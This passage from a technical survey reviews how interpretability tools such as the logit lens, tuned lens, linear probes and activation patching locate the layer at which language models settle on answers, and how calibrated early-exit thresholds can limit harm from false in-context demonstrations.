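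Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also suggest that larger models settle on an answer earlier, because the 2B model settles at 80% of its depth and the 8B model at 56%. They tested four models from four families, so the difference could easily reflect something other than size. For example, Granite, the smallest model, has the most layers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found nearly the opposite in reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, where the probability of the answer rose sharply near the last layers at 32B and much less sharply at 7B. The paper warns against treating this pattern as a general rule.

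### Fine-tuning, option labels and longer answers

To test whether fine-tuning changes the layer at which the answer is settled, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 questions for each dataset. The layer stayed the same in seven of eight cases. In the eighth, Llama on SuperGPQA, it moved from 23 to 18, although the paper describes the layer as invariant to fine-tuning. The late fall in accuracy also disappeared, with the tuned model scoring 0.31 after layer 18 and 0.40 at the end. Llama's original score on this dataset was close to chance, and the steepest step may be hard to locate when a model has only weak preferences.

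They conclude that the architecture, rather than training, determines the layer at which the final answer is settled. One pass of light fine-tuning is a weak test of this conclusion because it leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining intact. Training the same architecture from scratch on different data would be a better test.

Using different option labels on QASC, a dataset of science questions, did not change the layer at which the answer was settled either, but it did affect how much the later layers contributed. With letters, Qwen scored 0.70 after layer 25 and 0.72 at the end, while with roman numerals it scored 0.57 and 0.77. Testing only letters would therefore understate the contribution of Qwen's last eleven layers, which add 20 points with roman numerals. In Llama, accuracy before layer 18 was 0.28 with letters, 0.43 with arabic numerals and 0.42 with roman numerals, so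 the jump at that layer was smaller with numerals.

The lens tracks only the exact labels, so an answer may seem to settle later than it does. The researchers point out that "b" or "second" might rank highest at a middle layer before the capital "B" does. Gupta and colleagues saw something like this in Llama3-8B, where a lowercase letter sometimes represented one of the options well before all four capitals reached the top ranks.

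The evidence from longer answers is thin. The researchers had the models write out solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and examined the 10th, 50th, 100th and 200th tokens. In Qwen, the top token tended to stabilise at around layer 25, though less clearly than with multiple-choice questions, and the researchers already had that layer in mind when they looked. The 50th token of a solution may also be a comma or a number copied from the question, and the layer at which such a token stabilises doesn't show when the model settled on a solution.

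### Swapping hidden states between prompts

Patching experiments published in 2026 mostly find a band of layers where swaps change the answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, asked four models who holds a position, such as head of state or chief executive. The models sometimes named a former holder but gave the newer name when the question included a date ("As of 2024, who was..."). For these cases, the researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the dated question into the undated one and counted how often the answer changed. Layers are numbered from 0 in this table:

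| Model | Layers in model | Best layer | Answers changed there | Layers within 5 points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 23 | 72% | 22–27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23 | 85% | 22–27 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 | 82% | 18–31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 | 82% | 23–31 |

In all four models the band runs to the last layer, as expected, because a swap there imports the other run's prediction for the next token. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) leaves the final layer out of its own patching test for this reason. (The changes probably fall short of 100% because many names have several tokens, and a swap at the last layer affects only the first.) The layer where the band starts is therefore more informative than the layer where a swap works best. In Mistral, a swap at layer 18 works almost as well as one at layer 30.

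The best layer for changing an answer may be one where swaps rarely work. Hossain and colleagues also calculated the average shift that the date causes in the hidden state and added it to undated runs. Adding it at an early layer, where swaps changed less than 10% of answers, recovered at least as many newer names as adding it at the best swap layer. In Mistral, the early edit recovered 45% and the late one 32%.

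The result also depends on which token's state is swapped. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B choose "able" or "unable" in sentences such as "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run". Swapping the state at "yet" with the state at "so" from a matched sentence changed the answer in the early and middle layers. By the later layers, the last token's state presumably already contained the relevant information from that word. Swapping the last token's state flipped the answer at around layer 15 of 32. The paper also says that swaps in the higher layers can't reverse the output, which is puzzling because swapping the last token's whole hidden state at the final layer must reproduce the other run's prediction. The claim would make sense if it referred to swapping only what an individual layer adds, but the paper leaves this unclear.

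*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) used spatial questions about images that a model answered correctly with two options but wrongly when a third was added. Copying the last token's state in the middle-to-late layers from the two-option run into the three-option run corrected the wrong answers, and copying it in the other direction made the correct answers wrong.

Other results suggest that an answer can remain unsettled until very late. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* trained prefixes, short sequences of vectors placed before a prompt, that change a model's verdict on a syllogism. At layer 35 of a 40-layer Qwen model, restoring the answer token's original state removed only 5% of the change in the answer's score, while restoring the states of all the prompt's tokens removed 80%. The last five layers could therefore still move most of the prefix's effect from other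 tokens to the answer token. These prefixes are unlike ordinary text, so this may be an extreme case.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found no localised effect. In Llama-2 13B and Mistral 7B, the logit lens showed the choice between a right and a wrong answer being made in the late layers, but patching single layers did not identify where this happened. The computation may be spread over many layers, or the method may have missed it. In a third model, StableLM-2, an indexing error inserted a nearly final state in every swap. The model therefore seemed to recover fully from a swap at any layer, which would have suggested that its answer settles almost immediately.

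Comparing two models at the same layer can also be misleading if one model's answer is settled at an earlier layer than the other's. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compared a Llama model with an OLMo model using patches at layer 16, and found a difference of 1.03 on its measure. Llama's answer was already settled by that layer, but OLMo's was not. At layer 12, before either answer was settled, the difference was 0.26.

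### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues propose a more general account of why answers tend to settle in the second half of a network. From experiments on 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they hypothesise that the layers work in four overlapping stages:

1. Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the following layers work out properties such as which sense of "bank" a sentence intends.
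3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many components together turn these features into candidates for the next token.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress unlikely candidates and adjust the model's confidence.

Comparing probes with the logit lens gives the evidence for a change near the midpoint. A probe for word sense was most accurate in the middle layers, where the lens still spread its probability over many tokens. "Prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, then became more common, peaking at about 85% of the depth. In the last tenth or so, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumbered them. Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice, and repeating late blocks made the final predictions more confident, as expected if those layers sharpen the output.

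The hard decision layers, at 56% to 80% of the depth, all fall in the third stage. This is only weak evidence, because that stage covers much of the second half of the network. The last stage can do more than sharpen an answer that is already the most likely. When a prompt forbade a likely word and the model avoided it, the correction came in the last few of the model's 28 layers.

Lad and colleagues describe the stages as trends over a million tokens of ordinary text, with approximate boundaries. Individual tokens may not follow these trends, so we can't use the hypothesis to identify the layer at which a model settles on its answer to a particular prompt.

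## Classifiers trained on each layer

A probe can succeed at a middle layer where the logit lens shows no clear prediction, as Lad and colleagues found with word senses. The results can differ because the logit lens uses the model's own unembedding, while a probe learns a new decoder from labelled examples.

### How a probe differs from a lens

Most probes are linear. From a hidden state $h_\ell$, a linear probe predicts the class

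$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \,(U h_\ell + b)_k ,$$

where training adjusts the matrix $U$ and the vector $b$ until the predictions match the researcher's labels. A tuned lens, by contrast, learns to match the model's own output.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and only the first directly affects the scores of "positive" and "negative". At layer 16, the first coordinate is random, and the second is +1 for positive film reviews and −1 for negative ones. A probe learns to use the second coordinate and labels every review correctly, while a logit lens does no better than guessing. If no later part of the model uses the second coordinate, erasing it would leave the model's answers unchanged, and the probe's perfect accuracy would not show how the model answers.

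Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so a probe can also succeed by overfitting its training examples. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted a linear probe to 26 numbers using hidden states with 4,096 coordinates. The fit was perfect at every layer, so it could not show which layer represents numbers best. Testing a probe on new examples solves this problem, but a good score still shows only that the information is present.

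### Middle layers in text-embedding tasks

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of several models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, including classifying texts, clustering them by topic and ranking them by relevance. A text embedding is a single vector for a whole text, not the starting vector of one token. The models were Pythia, Llama 3, versions of Llama 3 retrained to produce embeddings, BERT (an older transformer that reads the whole text at once and learns to fill in missing words) and Mamba (which is not a transformer).

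On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers by chance could explain part of a 2-point gain, but could hardly explain a 16-point one. Clustering and ranking scores also depend on which texts have nearby vectors, so the last layer could contain the same information as a middle one and still do worse because its vectors are arranged for choosing the next token.

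Skean and colleagues explain the gain by compression and invariance. To measure compression, they put the hidden states of a prompt's tokens in the rows of a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$, and take the entropy

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

The entropy $S$ is zero if all the tokens' vectors lie along one direction, and $\log 10$ if they spread equally over ten. In Pythia, it drops sharply in the middle layers, which the researchers interpret as the model discarding detail and keeping what matters. They measure invariance by making small changes to a text, such as swapping characters, and checking whether its embedding stays nearly the same. Both kinds of measure correlated strongly with task performance in Pythia-410M.

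Some of their own results don't fit this explanation. BERT's entropy stays high across all its layers, yet its middle layers also beat its last layer. On LiDAR, one of the invariance measures, Pythia-410M's middle layers had the lowest scores, although a higher score is supposed to mean stronger invariance.

Skean and colleagues also tested five image transformers. Four kept improving up to the last layer, but the fifth, AIM, did best in the middle. AIM learns to predict the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token, and they conclude that this kind of training produces the mid-layer peak. BERT is again hard to explain this way, since it doesn't learn by predicting the next token.

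None of the 32 tasks uses misleading prompts, so the gains are not evidence of robustness. They may mean that middle layers are better for classification whatever the prompt. This can't be the main explanation of overthinking in GPT-J, because layer 16 scored slightly below the full model when the demonstrations were correct.

### Why the best layer depends on the tool

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found in *What do your logits know?* that the last layer of a model that accepts images and text can also be the best one to read. They showed three such models a picture and asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the picture from the models' hidden states, tuned-lens readings and final logits.

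The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes. The first score is accuracy in identifying the object's colour, where guessing would give 0.12. The second is the average error in counting the other objects, where a baseline prediction is off by 2.00.

| What the probe could see | Colour accuracy | Counting error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
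| Tuned-lens scores of "yes" and "no" at every layer | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "yes" and "no" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| Final logits of more tokens (two per layer of the model) | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Final logits of still more tokens (fifteen per layer) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain almost no information about the colour, but the logits of several dozen other tokens contain as much as the best hidden state. The final logits also contain some information about the number of other objects, although nobody had asked the model to count them.

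Fedzechkina and colleagues compared probes across the layers of three models. Probes on hidden states did best at an intermediate layer in all three models, though the last layer was typically about as good. Probes on tuned-lens outputs did best at the last layer, and intermediate layers were almost always significantly worse.

These results are compatible. A lens computes its scores from the hidden state, so the scores can't contain information about the picture that the state lacks. A small subset of the scores can contain much less, though the full list would lose little because a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, suppose the later layers copy the review's sentiment from the second coordinate into the first, with some noise. A probe on the hidden state would do no better than before, but a probe on the lens's scores would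 do much better. A fact can therefore be easiest to detect in the hidden state at a middle layer, even if it is easiest to detect in the token scores at the last layer.

Another of their results looks more like overthinking. When they added noise to the pictures, the models increasingly answered "no" when asked about objects that were there. On photographs with heavy noise, the tuned lens often still gave "yes" a high probability in the middle layers, and the probability fell only towards the end. But a middle layer that favoured "yes" for every photograph would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that those layers still detected the object.

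### Separating depth from a poor way of reading the last layer

A classifier trained on the last layer can score badly because the layer has lost the information or because the researcher's method fails to extract it. In *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026) designed a way to tell these causes apart in models trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. These models have hidden states for many electrodes and moments, which the researcher has to summarise before training a classifier. The usual method is to average all the hidden states, which discards differences between electrodes and between moments.

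Their method first finds the summary $r_L$ that works best for the last layer $L$. Keeping that summary fixed, it then finds the best layer $\ell$. If $P$ is performance on people whose recordings played no part in these choices, the two gains are

$$\Delta_{\text{readout}} = P(L, r_L) - P(L, r_{\text{mean}}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{depth}} = P(\ell, r_L) - P(L, r_L).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last layer scores 60 with a plain average and 68 with the best summary, and that a middle layer scores 70 with that same summary. Of the 10 points between 60 and 70, 8 come from the better summary and only 2 from the choice of layer.

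Across five models and three tasks, a better summary improved the last layer's results in all 15 cases. Switching to another layer improved results further in 12 of them, so part of the middle layers' advantage was real.

A classifier can do better with a middle layer than with the last layer even if the last layer has lost no useful information. Fu and colleagues predicted the middle layer's features from the last layer's, then gave the classifier the last layer's features plus whatever the prediction had missed. When both layers were compressed to 200 numbers, this addition raised the score of a model called CBraMod by 9.57 points on one dataset. The gain fell to 1.22 points when only the middle layer was compressed, and to −0.16 when neither was. The last layer had contained nearly all the useful information, but the compression had hidden it.

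Fine-tuning can also remove the middle layer's advantage. Fine-tuning CBraMod on the same dataset with small added matrices raised the last layer's score from 68.77 to 79.57, slightly above the 78.59 of the middle layer that had been best before. This result comes from only one model and one dataset.

The problem with averaging also affects text embeddings, which combine many tokens, but not a language model's next-token prediction, which comes from the last token alone. The order of the comparisons applies to both. For example, before concluding that GPT-J's late layers lost the correct label, we would want to train one probe on layer 16 and another on layer 28, using the same prompts with false labels. If the layer 28 probe recovered the true labels as well as the layer 16 probe, the late layers would have changed the model's answer without erasing the information needed to recover the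 correct one.

### Emotion in speech models

In Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, the last layer did contain much more than the model's answers reflected. Five models that accept spoken input heard an actor and had to choose between happy, sad, angry and neutral. The researchers compared three accuracies, all based on the final hidden state from which the model produces its answer. The first is the accuracy of the model itself. The second comes from a classifier trained on the logits of the four options, and the third from a probe trained on the whole hidden state. This table gives the results, in per cent, for one of two collections of recordings:

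| Model | Model's answer | Classifier on option logits | Probe on hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 91 | 94 | 95 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 70 | 90 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53 | 73 | 87 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40 | 59 | 86 |
| Phi-4-MM | 28 | 35 | 72 |

Qwen2-Audio loses most of its accuracy when it turns the logits into a choice. One reason is that models favour some options regardless of the recording, the same kind of bias that Halawi and colleagues' calibrated accuracy corrects for. Adjusting for each option's average probability, without labels, improved every model's answers on both collections by 1.0 to 13.9 points. Phi-4-MM's main problem is that its option logits contain little information about emotion, although its hidden state contains a lot.

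This is possible because the option logits depend on only a few directions in the hidden state. If $w_1, \dots, w_4$ are the unembedding rows for the four options, any part of the final state at right angles to all four has no effect on their logits. Peng and Nuchged looked for emotion outside these four directions at a layer near the top of each model. A probe using only three other directions identified the emotions of new speakers with 48% to 95% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing.

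To test whether the models used this information, they paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, and copied part of one recording's hidden state into the other's. Copying the part along the four option directions changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than copying the part along four random directions. They also copied the part along the four directions most useful to a probe outside the option directions, which added at most 2.1 points. In Qwen2-Audio, on the collection in the table, this second swap changed the hidden state more than twice as much as the first, so a smaller edit can't explain its weak effect.

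The result applies only to those four directions. In every model and collection, copying the entire hidden state changed more answers than copying the option directions alone, in the most extreme case 88% compared with 12%. Some information outside the option directions must therefore affect the answer, even though the directions the probe relied on mostly do not.

The tested layers, numbered 24 to 31, were also only one to four below the top of each model, where little computation remains to carry information into the option directions. The researchers tried eight depths only for Qwen2-Audio, on one collection. Swapping the outside directions had almost no effect at layer 16 but worked best at layer 20, where it pushed answers towards the other recording's emotion as often as swapping the option directions did. Its effect then weakened towards the output, so we can't infer from the tests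 near the top that middle layers don't use such information. Even at layer 20, however, the swap shifted the logits towards the other recording's emotion by only 0.19, usually too little to change the answer.

### Gambling choices

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, studied language models playing a simulated slot machine on which players lose money on average. They trained linear readouts on layer 22 of Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B to predict what share of its balance each model would bet. The readouts took their input from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden state as a small number of active features. After the researchers removed the effects of the balance and the round number, the readouts explained about 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's bets and 11% in LLaMA's, which is modest but clearly better than chance.

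The researchers built a second direction by subtracting the average hidden state in the most cautious quarter of rounds from the average in the boldest quarter, again controlling for the balance and the round. When they added this direction at layers 16 to 21 in Gemma and layers 14 to 19 in LLaMA, the bets rose with the amount added. Removing it lowered the average bet by 3.7% of the balance in Gemma and 5.2% in LLaMA. When they added the readout's direction at the same layers instead, the bets stayed within the range that random directions produced.

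Lee and colleagues conclude that the direction that reveals risk differs from the one that sets the bet. There is a good mathematical reason to expect this. A classifier can give a large weight to a coordinate that has no information about the label, because subtracting it cancels noise in an informative coordinate. The difference between the two classes' average hidden states is zero in that coordinate. Pushing along a probe's weights can therefore change parts of the hidden state that are unrelated to the behaviour.

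The comparison puts the readout direction at somewhat of a disadvantage, however, because the direction came from layer 22 and the researchers added it to earlier layers, where the model may use different coordinates. They chose those layers because adding a direction there changed the bets most, after an attempt at layer 22 alone had failed. The experiment shows that this readout direction doesn't control the bet, but the successful direction also came from the hidden states, so we can't conclude that the model uses none of the readable information about risk.

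### The size of numbers

Cacioli found that the layers of Llama-3-8B that best represent the ratios between numbers have less specific influence on comparisons than an early layer does. The study measured the distances between the hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the later layers, these distances closely followed the ratios between the numbers, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. The rank correlation with this pattern was 0.93 to 0.96 at the best layers.

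To test whether the model used this arrangement, Cacioli asked it which of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger, and shifted its hidden state along a direction associated with larger numbers. At layer 5 of 32, where the arrangement was weaker, the shift changed the probability of the answer by an average of 0.028, which was 4.07 times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the arrangement was strongest, the effect was only 1.22 times that of random directions. The paper gives the change at layer 23 as 0.001 in one place and 0.011 in another, but only 0.011 fits the ratio, since random directions changed the probability by 0.009. The difference between layers was smaller in Mistral-7B, where the ratios were 2.85 at layer 13 and 2.29 at layer 22.

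The direction came from the probe that fitted all 26 numbers perfectly, so many other directions would have fitted them equally well. Cacioli checked that this direction roughly matched the main one in which the hidden states varied. The comparison of layers was also exploratory. The planned test used ordinary digits, and the models compared these so accurately that the shifts could hardly affect their answers.

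The intervention at layer 23 may have failed because the model had already used the information, so it would also be too strong to conclude that the model never uses it. If the comparison is finished by then, changing the represented size of a number comes too late to affect the answer. In multiple-choice tests of Llama models of about this size, the answer often began to settle at around layers 15 to 18.

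Both models' hidden states also arranged durations and distances by ratio, but the models compared these quantities no better than chance. This may be because the questions mixed units, since the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" quite differently. Cacioli didn't repeat the test with a single unit.

### What a probe's success says about a decision

A model that perfectly follows swapped labels still has to tell good reviews from bad ones, because otherwise it couldn't consistently call the bad ones "positive". Suppose the prompt's labels are swapped and the model usually gives the wrong answer, but a probe at layer 16 recovers the true sentiment of 95% of new reviews. The probe would succeed whether the model had first chosen the correct label and later abandoned it, or had only been working out which wrong label to give.

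A correct logit-lens reading is somewhat better evidence of the model's decision than a correct probe prediction, because it shows that the state already favours the correct word when decoded with the model's own output layer. A probe trained on true labels can use any consistent difference between good and bad reviews to produce a correct answer. A probe trained on the model's answers would track the decision more closely, but, like a tuned lens, it could predict an answer that the model had not yet computed.

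The probe's success shows that the sentiment is available in a simple form at that layer. That may be enough for detecting the sentiment, whether or not the model uses it. To claim that the sentiment affects the decision, a researcher also has to change it at that layer and show that the answer moves in the expected direction, by more than it does after a random change of the same size. Even this would not show that the model had already made its choice at layer 16.

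## Choosing which layer to read

Halawi and colleagues found that layer 16 of GPT-J was more accurate than the full model by checking both against the right answers to their test questions. Someone with a new question has to choose which layer to read without knowing the right answer or, usually, whether the examples in the prompt are false.

### What the best layer depends on

Halawi and colleagues chose exit layers for eleven models, ranging from 15% to 75% of the way through the network. Seven lie between 57% and 75%, so a rough rule such as "a little past the middle" would often come close. The rule would be far off for Pythia-6.9B, whose exit layer is at 16%, even though the exit layer of Pythia-410M, from the same family, is at 58%.

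Models also differ in whether the last layer is worse than the middle. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) used probes to detect mathematics problems that have no answer. It reports AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Qwen-7B, one probe's AUROC was 0.963 at layers 17 to 19 and 0.845 at the last layer. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC at the last layer was close to each model's peak.

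Even within a single model, the best layer to read depends on the task. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, used a medical model to spot images unlike the ones it was meant to handle. The early layers did best on microscope slides of tissue, probably because the differences were mostly in fine texture, while the middle layers did best on brain scans, where the differences were anatomical.

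The best layer to read can also depend on the tool, since a probe and a lens can favour different layers of the same model. Two probes can disagree even at the same layer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same layers of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. They compared failed solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable with failed solutions that another attempt could have corrected. One probe scored the unrecoverable solution higher 76% of the time, and the other 40%. The probes differed in their training labels and several other settings, so we can't say which difference caused the reversal.

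Testing a particular model on a particular task with a particular tool could in principle settle all of this. Whether the prompt is misleading is harder to settle, because that can change from one prompt to the next. Late layers tend to help when the examples in the prompt are correct and hurt when they are false, so the person choosing a layer would need to know which kind they have, and if they knew the examples were false, they could delete them.

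### When an early exit pays

Someone who can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart can still ask how common false ones must be before an early exit is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the share of prompts with false demonstrations. If reading at an early layer costs $c$ points of accuracy on correct prompts and gains $g$ points on false ones, it changes average accuracy by

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c,$$

which is positive when $p > c/(c+g)$.

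For GPT-J at layer 16, $c$ is 1.54 points and $g$ is 10.30, so the break-even share is 1.54/11.84, or about 13%. If more than 13% of prompts contain false demonstrations, reading at layer 16 gives more correct answers than using the whole model. Removing only the late attention heads gives a slightly lower $c$ and nearly the same $g$, so the break-even share is about 10%.

The 13% break-even share is very uncertain. Each accuracy has a standard error of 1.4 to 1.5 points, so if the errors were independent, the loss of 1.54 points would have a standard error of 2.0. Both readings probably come from the same prompts, which would make the real uncertainty somewhat smaller. The true loss could be zero, in which case exiting early would improve overall accuracy however rare false prompts were. If the loss were one standard error higher, at 3.5 points, the break-even share would be 26%. The gain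 of 10.30 points is about five standard errors from zero, so there is little doubt that it is real.

The results for the other two models are less informative. GPT2-XL at layer 30 has a break-even share of about 16%, but its 0.5-point drop and 2.7-point gain are both small compared with their errors. GPT-NeoX at layer 32 does slightly better than the full model on both kinds of prompt, so there is no trade-off to calculate, though neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

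This calculation treats every wrong answer as equally bad. If a mistake caused by false examples did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share for GPT-J would fall to about 1.5%. But in these tests, every label in the false prompts was false. Prompts with only some false labels reduce the full model's accuracy less, so an early exit can recover less and the break-even share is presumably higher.

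### Choosing with hindsight

Some published figures make early exit look far more promising than this because the researchers chose the layer after checking the answer. In *RAEE*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked at questions that RoBERTa-Large, a model similar to BERT, got wrong at its last layer. For an average of 90.66% of these questions, at least one intermediate layer gave the right answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model could correct most of its errors by exiting at the right layer.

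But many layers have a chance to be right. If there are two labels and $m$ layers guess independently at random, the probability that at least one of them is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m .$$

With two labels, the chance that at least one random guess is right is 87.5% for three guesses and 93.75% for four, so four coin flips would beat the 90.66%. With six labels, it would take about 13 guesses to match it. RoBERTa-Large has 23 intermediate layers, but their predictions are far from independent, so this calculation doesn't give the chance rate for this model. Still, the figure can be high even if no layer can tell the labels apart. If one layer answered "positive" to every review and another answered "negative", one of them would be right on every review. The 75% ceiling that Kaya and colleagues found for image networks has the same weakness.

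Huang and colleagues also built a system that chooses the layer without seeing the answer. It first runs the model on labelled training examples and records which layers answer each one correctly and with high confidence. For a new input, it finds the 12 most similar training examples and exits at the layer with the best record on them, giving closer examples more weight. Across eight tasks, this raised RoBERTa-Large's average score from 54.05 to 63.41. On the film-review task SST-2, the score rose from 83.60 to 84.63. A perfect choice of layer would have given about 98 if the average hindsight rate applied to that task.

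Even the improvement from 54.05 to 63.41 may not come from better layers. Of the two useless layers described earlier, one always predicts "positive" and the other always predicts "negative". If a new review resembles positive training reviews, the system uses their records to choose the first layer and answers "positive". That answer comes from the labels of the similar reviews, since neither layer's prediction depends on the text of the new one.

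The pattern of the gains fits this explanation. In separating subjective from objective sentences, RoBERTa-Large scored 51.45, about the same as guessing, and the system scored 84.05. With Llama-3-8B, most of the average gain disappeared when the records included only training examples that the full model had answered correctly. Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to error correction by the intermediate layers, which would produce the same pattern. Comparing the system with a simple vote among the labels of the 12 similar examples would help distinguish the two explanations.

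### Is a general rule impossible, or only unknown?

There may still be a rule for choosing a good layer in advance, even though particular rules have failed. Researchers have tried rather few methods so far, and there seems to be no published theorem showing that such a rule is impossible.

No rule based only on the readings from a model's layers can always choose a layer that gives the answer the user wants. Suppose two people send a model the same film-review prompt with swapped labels. One swapped them by mistake and wants the answer "negative" for a bad review. The other is using the words as a code and wants "positive". Because the prompts are identical, the hidden states and readings are identical at every layer. The rule must therefore choose the same layer for both people, and one of them will get the wrong answer. The rule also needs information about which answer is wanted, such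 as knowledge of who writes the prompts or labelled examples of similar prompts.

A rule can still work well on average. If mistaken labels are much more common than private codes, a rule that always treats the swap as a mistake will usually be right. Positive formal results exist under assumptions like this, and the most relevant one comes from the work that replicated overthinking in a newer Llama model.

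### Calibrating a threshold instead of naming a layer

Wynn and colleagues want to limit the harm a bad prompt can do while keeping the benefit of a good one. In their example, a hurried nurse gives a model a case with the wrong urgency label, which makes the model's other urgency ratings less reliable. Their method chooses a confidence threshold rather than a single best layer, so the exit layer varies from prompt to prompt.

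Like the early-exit system of Schuster and colleagues, the new system takes its answer from the first layer whose confidence reaches the threshold $\lambda$. Confidence here is the highest probability that the layer gives to any of the allowed labels. If no layer reaches the threshold, including the last, Schuster and colleagues' system uses the full model's output, which helps little when the prompt itself is the problem. The new system instead runs the model again without the demonstrations or other supplied context and uses that answer.

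Both of Schuster and colleagues' guarantees take the full model's output on the same prompt as the standard, so an early exit that repeats a mistake caused by false examples passes. Wynn and colleagues instead compare each answer with the one the model gives without the context:

$$\ell_c = \text{error of the system with context} - \text{error of the model without context}.$$

In a classification task, an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. The loss $\ell_c$ is therefore 1 if the context turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 if it didn't affect correctness.

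Suppose we try one threshold on 400 labelled prompts, half of them with false demonstrations (the numbers here are invented). The context changes 32 answers from right to wrong, all on prompts with false demonstrations, and 80 from wrong to right, all on prompts with correct ones. The average loss is (32 − 80)/400 = −0.12, so the system does better than a model that ignores the context. If we accept a loss of up to 0.05, or five extra errors per 100 questions, this threshold looks safe.

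The average loss on 400 prompts could be low by chance, so Wynn and colleagues use a statistical procedure called Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, it starts from the hypothesis that the true average loss is above the tolerance. It accepts the threshold only if the calibration results would be very unlikely under that hypothesis, with a correction for testing many thresholds. The procedure suits this problem because the average loss can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, while many related methods assume it moves in only one direction.

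The version of Learn-then-Test that they use requires losses between 0 and 1, and $\ell_c$ can be −1. Schuster and colleagues dealt with negative losses by setting them to zero. In our example, that would hide the 80 repaired answers and give an average of 32/400 = 0.08, so the threshold would fail. Wynn and colleagues instead rescale both the loss and the tolerance $\epsilon$. For a loss between $a$ and $b$,

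$$\ell' = \frac{\ell_c - a}{b - a}, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon - a}{b - a}.$$

With $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, losses of −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and 1. A tolerance of 0.05 becomes (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525, and the average loss of −0.12 becomes 0.44. Their proof only needs the average of $\ell'$ to be below $\epsilon'$ exactly when the average of $\ell_c$ is below $\epsilon$, which holds because both sides have gone through the same increasing function.

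We can now see what the 400 prompts are worth. In its simplest form, Hoeffding's inequality says that if the true rescaled loss were above 0.525, the chance of observing an average of 0.44 or less would be at most

$$e^{-2n(0.525-0.44)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts. This is 0.003 for 400 prompts, which is strong evidence that the threshold is safe. With only 100 prompts it would be 0.24, which is hardly evidence at all. (Wynn and colleagues use a sharper bound, but more data helps in the same way.) If a threshold passes, the guarantee is that its true average loss is within the tolerance, with a probability the user sets in advance, such as 95%.

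### What Wynn and colleagues found

They tested the method on eight classification tasks with Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and LayerSkip versions of both, which have extra training to improve their intermediate predictions. The tasks covered sentiment, hate speech, topics and question types. They used half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing.

They also replaced the usual labels with unrelated words, because the models seemed to have memorised some of the datasets. For example, the prompt instructed the model to output "river" for world news and "stone" for sport. This removes an ambiguity in Halawi and colleagues' experiment, where the model could have taken swapped labels as a new convention. Here the instruction defines the labels, so the false demonstrations contradict it. Accuracy under false demonstrations still peaked at an intermediate layer and fell later on all eight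 tasks, at least in the LayerSkip version of Llama-3-8B, the model for which they plotted it.

The average loss stayed within the tolerance for every model and task. At a tolerance of 0.05, rescaling the loss reduced the number of layers run by an average of 53% compared with setting negative losses to zero. That reduction is relative to another early-exit method, not to the full model. On most datasets, some thresholds also beat the full model on false prompts and gave up no more than 5% of the accuracy gained from correct demonstrations.

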